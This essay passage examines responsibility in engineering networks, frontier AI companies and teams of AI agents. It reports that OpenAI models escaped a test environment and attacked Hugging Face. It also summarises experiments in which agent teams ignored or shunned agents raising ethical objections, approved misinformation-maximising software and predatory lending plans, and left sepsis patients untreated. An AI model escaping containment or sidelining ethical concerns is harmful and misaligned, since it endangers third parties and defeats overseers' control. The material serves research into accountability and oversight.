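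Doorn's thesis opens with a case in which no one corrected a dangerous design. In 1982, a crew in Texas was hoisting the last section of an antenna onto a television tower, and microwave baskets on its side got in the way of the cables. The crew's firm asked the antenna's manufacturer for permission to remove the baskets. The manufacturer refused because it had been held liable on an earlier job after someone reinstalled the baskets badly. The crew then designed a makeshift extension for the lifting point without consulting an engineer, and asked the manufacturer to review the plan. The manufacturer refused again, for fear of liability. The extension's bolts failed and five people died. The crew's firm had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, and the bolts had only half the strength they should have had.

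Making the manufacturer responsible for checking the calculation was obviously the effective choice, since it employed engineers who could have done so. The manufacturer could object that it was unfair to make it answer for another firm's improvised design. This objection is predictable, but it is a poor reason to refuse to look at a drawing when five lives are at stake. An agreement limiting the manufacturer's liability for the review would have made this division of responsibility fairer and probably made the manufacturer more willing to help.

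Unfairness can also make a division of responsibility less effective over time. Doorn gives the example of a group that votes to make the same person take the minutes at every meeting. This works at first because somebody always has the job, but the minutes may get worse as that person becomes resentful. The same could happen with a safety check if one partner feels the others have pushed it onto them.

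### Eight engineers in a room of laptops

Doorn looked for a way to divide responsibility fairly and effectively, and tried it out on ALwEN, a project that began in December 2007. Its partners included several universities, a consortium of 12 small and medium-sized firms, two industrial research institutes and a clinical research centre for rehabilitation technology. They were developing sensors for the body and the home, and their test case was a system to track the daily activities of a patient with chronic lung disease.

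Doorn began attending the project in September 2008 and later interviewed 13 people from the different partners. She asked them which moral issues the project raised and what they understood by "social acceptance", one of its stated goals. The technical researchers mostly thought that experts, meaning the clinical researchers and perhaps the ethicist, should judge whether the system was acceptable. The clinical researchers thought the test was whether patients would use it. As in the sewage project, each group tended to look to people at a later stage for the answer.

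She then invited eight participants to a workshop. Four led parts of the project, and the others were a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student, a systems architect and a researcher from the rehabilitation centre. All eight had a background in engineering. Each had a laptop and could comment and vote anonymously.

Before the workshop, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their general moral outlook. Doorn then gave them a list of tasks drawn from the interviews, such as setting the security requirements, monitoring risks, deciding who could see patients' data, and making sure patients and clinicians were able and willing to use the system. Working alone, each participant assigned every task to one of the project's activities, such as software research or clinical experiments, or declared it outside the project. They then discussed what makes a person responsible, argued online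 about their disagreements, and assigned the tasks again. The session ended with a discussion of the remaining disagreements.

The participants used three main kinds of argument. Four worried about a fair workload, and one of them insisted that no single activity could deal with all the issues. Another participant wanted to know who was best equipped for each task and thought the team should first build something that worked. The rest emphasized users and society, and one of them asked, "Where is the customer?"

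Doorn matches these arguments to her three rationales. The match is good for consequences, reasonable for rights, and weaker for desert. A fair workload is about sharing effort, and someone who deserves no blame can still have too much to do.

In the first round, the participants spread the tasks across many activities. In the second, they assigned more to project management and the clinical partners, and placed few outside the project. They all agreed that the project should move from research towards experiments, in the laboratory or with patients. Soon afterwards, the team met to discuss what clinical experiments would require. Ten months after the workshop, Doorn held two interviews about its lasting effects and concluded that partners had taken up most of the neglected issues.

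However, the agreement was far from complete. In Doorn's summary of the participants' views, four gave the main responsibility to clinical experiments, three to project management (two of them only in part), and one to software research. Some took the result to mean that ethics was everyone's joint effort, which comes close to making no one in particular responsible. Making project management responsible is more definite, but one participant pointed out that the managers sometimes lacked the authority to delegate.

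### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Doorn took her procedure from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different religions and moral views could accept the same basic institutions as just. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Each person tests the principles by looking for a wide reflective equilibrium, in which their judgments about particular cases, their moral principles and their broader theories all fit together. If they do not fit, the person may revise any of them.

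In Doorn's version, the judgments are about who should do what, the principles are the rationales for assigning tasks, and the theories are general views about ethics. A division of tasks is justified if it fits into every participant's equilibrium. Suppose a sewage network proposes that the laboratory use a new grant to study the emissions. One partner accepts this because the laboratory knows most about the subject, another because the grant keeps the workload fair, and a third because the neighbours have a right to know what is in their water. They can all accept the division as justified without agreeing on what makes people responsible.

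This differs from a bargain, in which a partner accepts a division it thinks unfair in order to get something else. Such a bargain may collapse when the partner no longer needs what it got in return. Doorn's participants disagreed about principles but moved closer together on particular tasks. Rawls mostly had the reverse in mind, since he expected people to agree on basic principles and still disagree about particular decisions.

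The workshop gives Doorn some support. Participants with a similar moral outlook tended to use similar arguments, but their arguments did not predict where they placed the tasks, and people who cared about different things sometimes chose the same activity. With only eight participants, the workshop shows that people can agree for different reasons, but not that they commonly do. Doorn acknowledges that she cannot separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of holding a workshop. Comparing the procedure with an ordinary meeting about the same list of tasks would help distinguish the two.

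In the procedure, Doorn would let an ethicist raise neglected issues and tell the team that it lacks some expertise, but not decide who takes which task, because only the participants can tell whether a division fits their convictions. One ALwEN participant told Doorn that the ethicist, as the specialist, should make the decisions on ethical points.

### Who was not in the room

Critics of consensus point out that powerful participants often get what they want and present it as agreement. Doorn's main protection against this was anonymity, which let a doctoral student contradict a project leader without being identified. She also argues that the partners in a research network are more or less equals. That was plausible for ALwEN, where the firms were not yet competing with one another. She expects more strategic behaviour from large companies, or in controversial projects such as developing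 military equipment.

Anonymity does not help a partner that is outnumbered. The rehabilitation centre had one of the eight places, and the group moved much of the responsibility towards clinical work. This may have been the right decision, since trials are a good way to learn whether patients can live with the system, but it was also convenient for the engineers. In a later exercise about bacteria built into food packaging, the participants also discussed the issues and voted repeatedly. According to *The Food Warden*, by the third vote, at least a clear majority had placed five of the 11 issues in the research and development phase, including the danger that the bacteria might survive outside the package. All five concerned the design, so they went to the people who could change it.

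No patients took part in the ALwEN workshop. Doorn argues that users do not have to help divide the work as long as somebody represents their interests and the final division includes the task of looking after them. This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves engineers to judge what patients would object to. After the workshop, the team made more effort to involve users. People who live downstream from a sewage plant are harder to include, because nobody knows who they are until someone chooses a site.

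The most serious objection is that everyone may accept a bad division. The researchers and users in the sewage project would probably have accepted theirs, because they all thought the emissions were negligible. Doorn replies that acceptance counts only if it comes from a good discussion. Following van de Poel and Zwart, she requires that the discussion include everyone with a reasonable stake and that the participants be willing to learn from one another and reconsider their views. Including the worried experts from neighbouring fields might well have exposed the false confidence about emissions, but the partners would first have had to realize that these experts were relevant.

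The ALwEN workshop did not test this ability to find hidden problems, because Doorn supplied the list of tasks. In the sewage project, outsiders found the missing task. Doorn hopes that engineers will learn to find such problems themselves, through better education and through funders that require applicants to discuss ethical and social issues, but she worries that applicants will treat the requirement as a formality. Funders are the closest thing many networks have to a common superior, and they could ask for something more specific. Before paying for a larger plant, they could require the partners to list the unanswered questions about it and name who is responsible for each.

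## Who answers for safety in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Everyone there works for the same chief executive, whereas the partners in a research network have no common superior. The company can therefore assign every known hazard to somebody. A European code describes how to do this, and the companies publish policies on who approves a new model. These documents are less clear about which person must answer for a mistaken approval.

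### The people behind one release

In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, could be unusually good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

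Many people contribute to such a model before anyone outside the company uses it. Data teams choose what it learns from, and training teams decide how it learns. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, sets out most of the later steps. Evaluators test the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Their results go into a Capabilities Report. Engineers build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how customers use it, and a Safeguards Report describes how well these work. Product managers choose the features and the customers. A Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides,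 and a committee of the board can review the decision. (AI agents now do part of the work as well, which raises separate problems.)

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) describes three ways a risk can go unaddressed: nobody is responsible for it, two teams each think the other is handling it, or its owner lacks the expertise, information or time to deal with it.

Testing is a likely place for a risk that no team is checking for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's framework focuses mainly on deployment. A model with "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only a "Critical" model must also have them during development. OpenAI can review a model earlier if it expects severe risks, but this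 depends on someone expecting them. If the evaluators regard containment as the security team's job, and the security team worries mainly about people breaking in, nobody may be checking whether the model could escape.

Changes to a product can produce the second kind. Suppose a product manager decides to let customers retrain a released model on their own data. The framework requires a new review if the change makes the existing reports inapplicable, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. But the group can only decide cases that someone brings to it, and the product manager may assume that the evaluators tested retrained versions when the evaluators have not heard of the plan.

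How a company divides its safety staff also matters. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and split its work by subject among existing teams. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

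The worry that no one sees the whole picture is reasonable. An attacker might use a model to break into a laboratory's ordering system and then to plan what to do with the materials. The cybersecurity lead could correctly judge the break-in minor, and the biology lead could correctly judge the plan useless without the materials. OpenAI's answer is also fair, since a single head of safety can put the two judgments together. But the company named the executive to whom this work reported while disputing a news story, and according to Constantin, it had not done so before.

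### Four responsibilities in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those that could cause large-scale harm to society. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other means. The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

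The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers responsibility in Commitment 8. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation" and to allocate four of them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
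| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether all of this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

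The last column is a safe harbour, so a company that follows it is presumed to have fulfilled the code's measure. A company may allocate the four responsibilities differently if that suits its structure. Smaller companies can make one board member responsible for oversight, and their monitoring executive may have other duties.

The heads of research and product are responsible for safety because they control the work that creates the risk. They decide what to train and when to launch, so they could not easily claim that they lacked the power to prevent a harm. Making a separate safety department responsible would let them treat safety as somebody else's concern.

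The same people are badly placed to check themselves. A head of product who has promised customers a model by March has a strong reason to find February's test results reassuring. Under the code, the monitoring executive therefore "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk. This rule is meant to prevent arrangements like the one in Uber's self-driving unit, where the head of operations also had the safety manager's duties.

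However, the separation is incomplete. Measure 8.1 does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release, and it allows that executive to report to a chief executive who wants to launch. The assurance role partly makes up for this because its holder reports to the board, but an auditor is more likely to discover that a company has been ignoring its monitoring executive than to prevent a particular bad decision.

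Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to see that people with these responsibilities get appropriate resources: staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more here than in a bank, because testing a large model takes a good deal of it and the research and product teams want the same machines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A monitoring executive is not very independent if they have to ask the head of research for that much capacity.

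Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one. In its examples, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and their incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys show that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. The company acts on internal reports, reminds workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy, and does not retaliate against those who go to the authorities. These are only examples, so a company could satisfy some and neglect others. The surveys are probably the most useful, provided that companies begin them before anything goes wrong. At Boeing, investigators tried to survey staff afterwards.

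CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The code still regulates companies rather than individuals. Executives do not need a regulator's approval to take any of the four roles, and the code sets no personal penalty for neglecting them. It contributes to individual accountability mainly by requiring a company to assign each role to someone inside it before a failure, and to record its key decisions about risk.

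### The three lines of defence

The code's scheme closely follows the three lines of defence, which TSB also used. The first line (the business departments) corresponds to ownership, the second (the risk department) to monitoring, and the third (internal audit) to assurance. The board oversees all three.

Schuett writes that the model's origins are unclear but that it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those familiar with the model said their organization used it. But in 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or smaller AI laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted it, although the big companies had internal auditors.

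He proposed a version for them. Research leads or product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, and one executive would have final responsibility. He advised against splitting that final responsibility between executives, because this can dilute it. A chief risk officer would lead the second line, and internal auditors would report directly to the board. The code's version is very similar and uses the same phrase, "cascading responsibility structure", for the way duties pass down from executives to managers.

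Schuett also recommended that AI companies generally avoid using their existing technical safety, ethics and policy teams as the second line. These teams look like a natural fit, but their members rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. A researcher who studies how models deceive people may be excellent at it and still not consider it her job to tell the head of product that a launch is unsafe.

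The model has well-known weaknesses. People in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only what they choose to show. Schuett quotes the objection that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which is a fair summary of the problem of many hands. Two of the three lines failed at TSB, although the bank had all of them in place.

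There is also hardly any evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, though there is some evidence about internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the finding concerns only perceptions. Schuett concludes that the model would probably reveal some gaps that companies would otherwise miss. That seems right, but he acknowledges that his argument rests on plausibility.

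Internal audit might make the most difference in AI companies. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for it partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, so a board cannot rely on routine reporting to learn about them. He also warns that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on individual auditors' ability to recognize bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how much technical access auditors need and how to balance their independence against information security. A company will trust its own employees with its most sensitive research more readily than it will trust an outside firm, but those employees depend on it for their salaries, a conflict between knowledge and independence that Thompson's overseers also faced.

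### Who approves a model at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on severe risks. The policies differ in how clearly they identify who approves a release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, 15 April 2025 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
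| Basis for the decision | A Risk Report by internal experts, with criticism from colleagues | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | A "safety case", an argument that the risks are acceptably low |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | The Launch Review forum |
| Role of directors | The board hears of the decision, and must approve it in one kind of case | The board may reverse the decision | Some directors of the parent company sit on a related council |
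| What the company publishes | Risk Reports, with redactions | Test results and reasons for deployment, sometimes in summary | The framework, with a dated list of versions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to naming someone who answers for safety. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approves decisions about developing and deploying models, checks whether the policy has enough resources, interprets it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the "ultimate determination" on a Risk Report. If both have to agree, either can stop a release, so both meet the control condition.

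This officer's job combines what the European code calls ownership, which includes approving releases, and monitoring, which includes checking that everyone follows the policy. An officer who approved a model too hastily would be a poor judge of a complaint about it. To guard against this, Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. An outside party also reviews about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. The policy does not bar the officer from also running research or product development, though Anthropic handles some of its legal obligations in separate documents.

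After the decision, the two executives send the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Usually the board and the trust are only notified, but both must approve the report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major part in the decision. This argument holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. It closely resembles the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", so there is good reason to make more people sign off on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the approval requirement as an additional commitment for special cases. The requirement would be stronger if the policy specified who judges whether the argument played a major part. If the two executives judge this themselves, they can influence whether they need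 the board's approval.

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and company leaders may act without it. They also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so the group avoids the puzzles that arise when a committee votes. If the company goes ahead with a release the group recommended against, the group's members have a good excuse that the chief executive lacks.

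The framework also lets the board reverse a decision. This is a real check, but the board may use it only after a model is in use. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

OpenAI wrote a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Its section on the allocation of responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board exercises oversight. The section does not identify which executives hold the ownership, monitoring or assurance roles, so a member of the public could not learn from it which executive owns the risk of a cyberattack, for example. OpenAI may well have assigned these roles, since the document is a public summary and the European regulator receives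 the full version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may soon be out of date. In the 2025 version, the company promised to update it again before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and two weeks later the company rated Astra Critical.

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to assess. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", alongside a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to ConductAtlas's summary of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before a model becomes generally available. These descriptions don't identify any individual. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin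 and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. If a forum approved a model that then caused serious harm, investigators would first have to find out who sat on the forum and who could have objected, as they did with the 34 people on the Challenger call.

### What American law and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main provisions require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they protect whistleblowers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

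Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike the other two laws, it provides for an auditor who can compare what a company published with what its staff did.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know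 the standards.

All of these duties fall on companies. A developer that misses New York's deadline may pay a fine, but these summaries mention no rule that holds a particular executive responsible for the delay. The accord calls for safety teams, which could easily become another group that advises without deciding. The European code goes furthest, since a company that follows it must assign each of the four responsibilities to particular people or bodies, but its legal consequences also fall on the company.

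| Rule | Binding? | Must someone inside hold a particular role? | Personal penalty for failing in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is law | Yes, four roles | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes | Not among the duties described above | Not among the penalties described above |
| White House accord | No | A safety team and an outside auditor | No |

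### Making executives personally answerable

The mildest proposal, which Schuett and the European code recommend, is for each company to designate the responsible executives itself. A stronger one is to require a signed statement, as California's SB 1047 would have done had the governor not vetoed it in 2024. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance every year. The most demanding option is to copy the British rules for banks, including personal penalties for failing to take reasonable steps. It is unclear from the British record how much these rules change behaviour, so the case for copying them depends largely on whether they would work in AI companies at all.

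One objection is that much of the harm from AI is unforeseeable. A model may acquire an ability that nobody trained it to have and no test revealed. Punishing an executive for the resulting harm would ignore the epistemic condition.

A test of reasonable steps deals with most of this, because it concerns what the executive did before the harm. Some kinds of surprise are also foreseeable. OpenAI's framework treats every measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users will find better ways to draw them out. An executive who accepts this should also expect the tests to miss something. Reasonable steps would then include watching how people use the model and being ready to restrict it. If harm occurs despite these steps, it may be that no individual is to blame, but the company should still pay for it.

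The harder problem is deciding what counts as reasonable in an industry with few settled practices. If a regulator compares executives with their competitors, carelessness at one company helps excuse carelessness at the others. A written standard such as the European code would be a better benchmark, if someone revises it often enough.

Another objection is that companies will appoint a token officer. They could hire a respected safety expert, give the expert an impressive title and a small staff, and leave the important decisions to other people. After a disaster, the expert would be formally responsible but could reasonably say that others had made those decisions.

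Aviation addresses this by requiring the accountable executive to control the money and staff. A similar rule for AI would have to name whoever can stop a release. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or the delegate, and at Anthropic it is apparently the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind would first have to say who on the forum makes the final decision.

But this answer conflicts with the separation of monitoring from research and product. An independent monitor may have little power over a release, because the people with the most power over it are the least independent. A law could resolve this by making each executive responsible for a different task. The executive who approves the release would answer for accepting the risk. The monitoring executive would answer for whether the risk assessment was honest and complete, and whether it reached the people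 deciding. A monitoring executive who warned them clearly but was overruled would have met that responsibility.

Naming several people for narrow duties also makes it harder to blame one of them for everything. Prosecutors tried one Boeing pilot over the 737 MAX, and the British regulator fined one manager at TSB, although many people contributed to both failures. A single named AI executive could become a moral crumple zone, like Uber's test driver, and colleagues might leave safety to that person, as the TSB case suggests. A record of who received which warning helps protect an executive whom others didn't inform.

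It would not remove the risk entirely, because whoever left the clearest written statement would still be the easiest person to blame, as Abarca may have been. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating a missing record as a failure in itself. An executive who approved a release in conversation would then be worse off than one who wrote down the reasons.

The strongest practical objection to personal penalties is that they could slow the reporting of problems. An executive who might lose their career over an incident has a reason to call it a minor malfunction, or to consult lawyers before telling anyone. AI regulators depend on companies for information about models that outsiders cannot inspect, so they would lose more from silence than most regulators do.

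The European code already recognizes that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A law could go further and punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself. It could also protect people who report honest mistakes, as aviation rules do, but not executives who ignore the reports.

Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it becomes "aware" that its model was involved. At General Motors, staff delayed the start of a similar deadline for well over a year by keeping the ignition switch problem from the only committee that could declare a defect. An AI company could do the same if it counts as "aware" only once its senior executives know. The deadline should begin when any employee has good evidence of the model's involvement, and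 a named executive should be responsible for getting that evidence to the person who files the report.

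## Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents now do much of the engineering work in AI companies, so some of the many hands are no longer human. An agent can write faulty software, skip a test or approve another agent's mistake. But on most accounts it makes no sense to blame the agent, so the question is which of the people who assigned, supervised and approved its work are responsible.

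### Matthias and the machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that those people may have an excuse too (summarized in Krook 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but an autonomous machine may act in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. Society then has to ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do, which Matthias called a responsibility gap. In the gap van de Poel and colleagues describe, the group is still responsible. Matthias's gap is wider because even the company may be excused.

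Krook applies the problem of many hands to AI agents. The law cannot hold an agent responsible because the agent has no legal personhood and no guilty mind. Neither the developer nor the user can fully predict what it will do. A single agent can also have many hands behind it, because it follows the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and reacts to what its tools and other agents send it.

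Unpredictability is a weaker excuse than Matthias suggests. By Dennis Thompson's standard, executives are responsible for a mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. A manager may not know which file an agent will wrongly delete, but anyone who works with agents knows that they sometimes do things nobody asked for, so giving one access to a live customer database without a backup is negligent. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before and no reasonable test would reveal, but these become fewer as incidents are reported.

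An agent can still have a task, such as testing a program before release. A human tester who neglects the task may be to blame, but if an agent neglects it, we have to ask who decided to rely on the agent and whether they had good reason to.

### One agent against an organization

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. They use "aligned" to mean behaving as the developer's published principles require. They set 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, the agents worked as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client, in situations based on conduct that American regulators had penalized. In the other two, they wrote software. One program recommended news articles, the most popular of which were often misinformation.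 The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A grading model rated the ethics of the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more tasks, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

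In one task, the client was a bank whose most profitable borrowers were poorer households that kept refinancing and paying late fees. A single agent refused to help the bank target them and suggested fairer loans. A team of agents recommended looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a section on keeping records to defend the practice to regulators.

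Shen and colleagues trace the difference mainly to how the teams divided the work. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent objected, others ignored it and stopped emailing it. In one software run, an agent approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had itself written a more balanced method.

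The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but did not shrink on the news recommender task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

### Why the teams missed more patients

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) reports a second experiment by some of the same researchers, who looked for the cause of the gap and for ways to close it. They used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. In the software tasks, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents shared their files but could not message one another.

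The sepsis program had to classify 100 test patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 percent of the cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because that budget covers treatment for only 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose between overspending and leaving sick patients untreated.

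The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on the news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot assume that a model whose teams do well on one task will also do well in teams on another.

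Another model then read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix the problem. It had to support every "yes" with a quotation. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that saw the problem ignored it, argued that it needed no fixing, or left it to another agent.

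Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 4 points. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the teams did worse because they checked and corrected less. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but could not assign the behaviour, so something else may have affected both the behaviour and the results. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16 percent of the gap, and even that may be due to chance.

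### The remedies that failed and the ones that worked

The table shows by how many percentage points four changes improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
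| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The group chat let all nine agents talk to one another. On the sepsis task it helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat, but it was unreliable overall.

The researchers also tried mutual critique, through separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the project manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. Requiring coders to take safety concerns to the manager also failed, perhaps because such a rule has no effect until somebody notices a problem.

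The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and the manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work and gave to every coder along with its part. The document did not lead agents to test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. Only the safety lead and the document together worked fairly reliably, and even with both, the Opus 4.6 team's news recommender was 8 points behind the single agent's. On the consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent.

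A lead that is allowed to rewrite everything is similar to the single agent, since it is the only coder responsible for the whole system. But the other seven coders still do most of the work, so a company can keep the speed of a team and pay for one agent to review the result as a whole.

### Bystanders

Srinivasan and colleagues call what they found "diffusion of responsibility", a term from social psychology. Naumov and Tao use the term differently, for outcomes that several people could each have prevented. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording of what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85 percent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané concluded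 that people feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead.

Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in 2011 and confirmed the effect, but found that it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present. These findings are compatible, because each person in a larger crowd may be less likely to help even though the victim is more likely to get help from someone.

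The teams of agents only loosely resemble Darley and Latané's students, all of whom heard the seizure. On the sepsis task, some agent noticed the missed patients in only about 27 percent of the ordinary teams' runs, so most runs had no bystander. That looks more like Diane Vaughan's structural secrecy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that takes the initiative outside it can cause harm too.

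### What this says about human organizations

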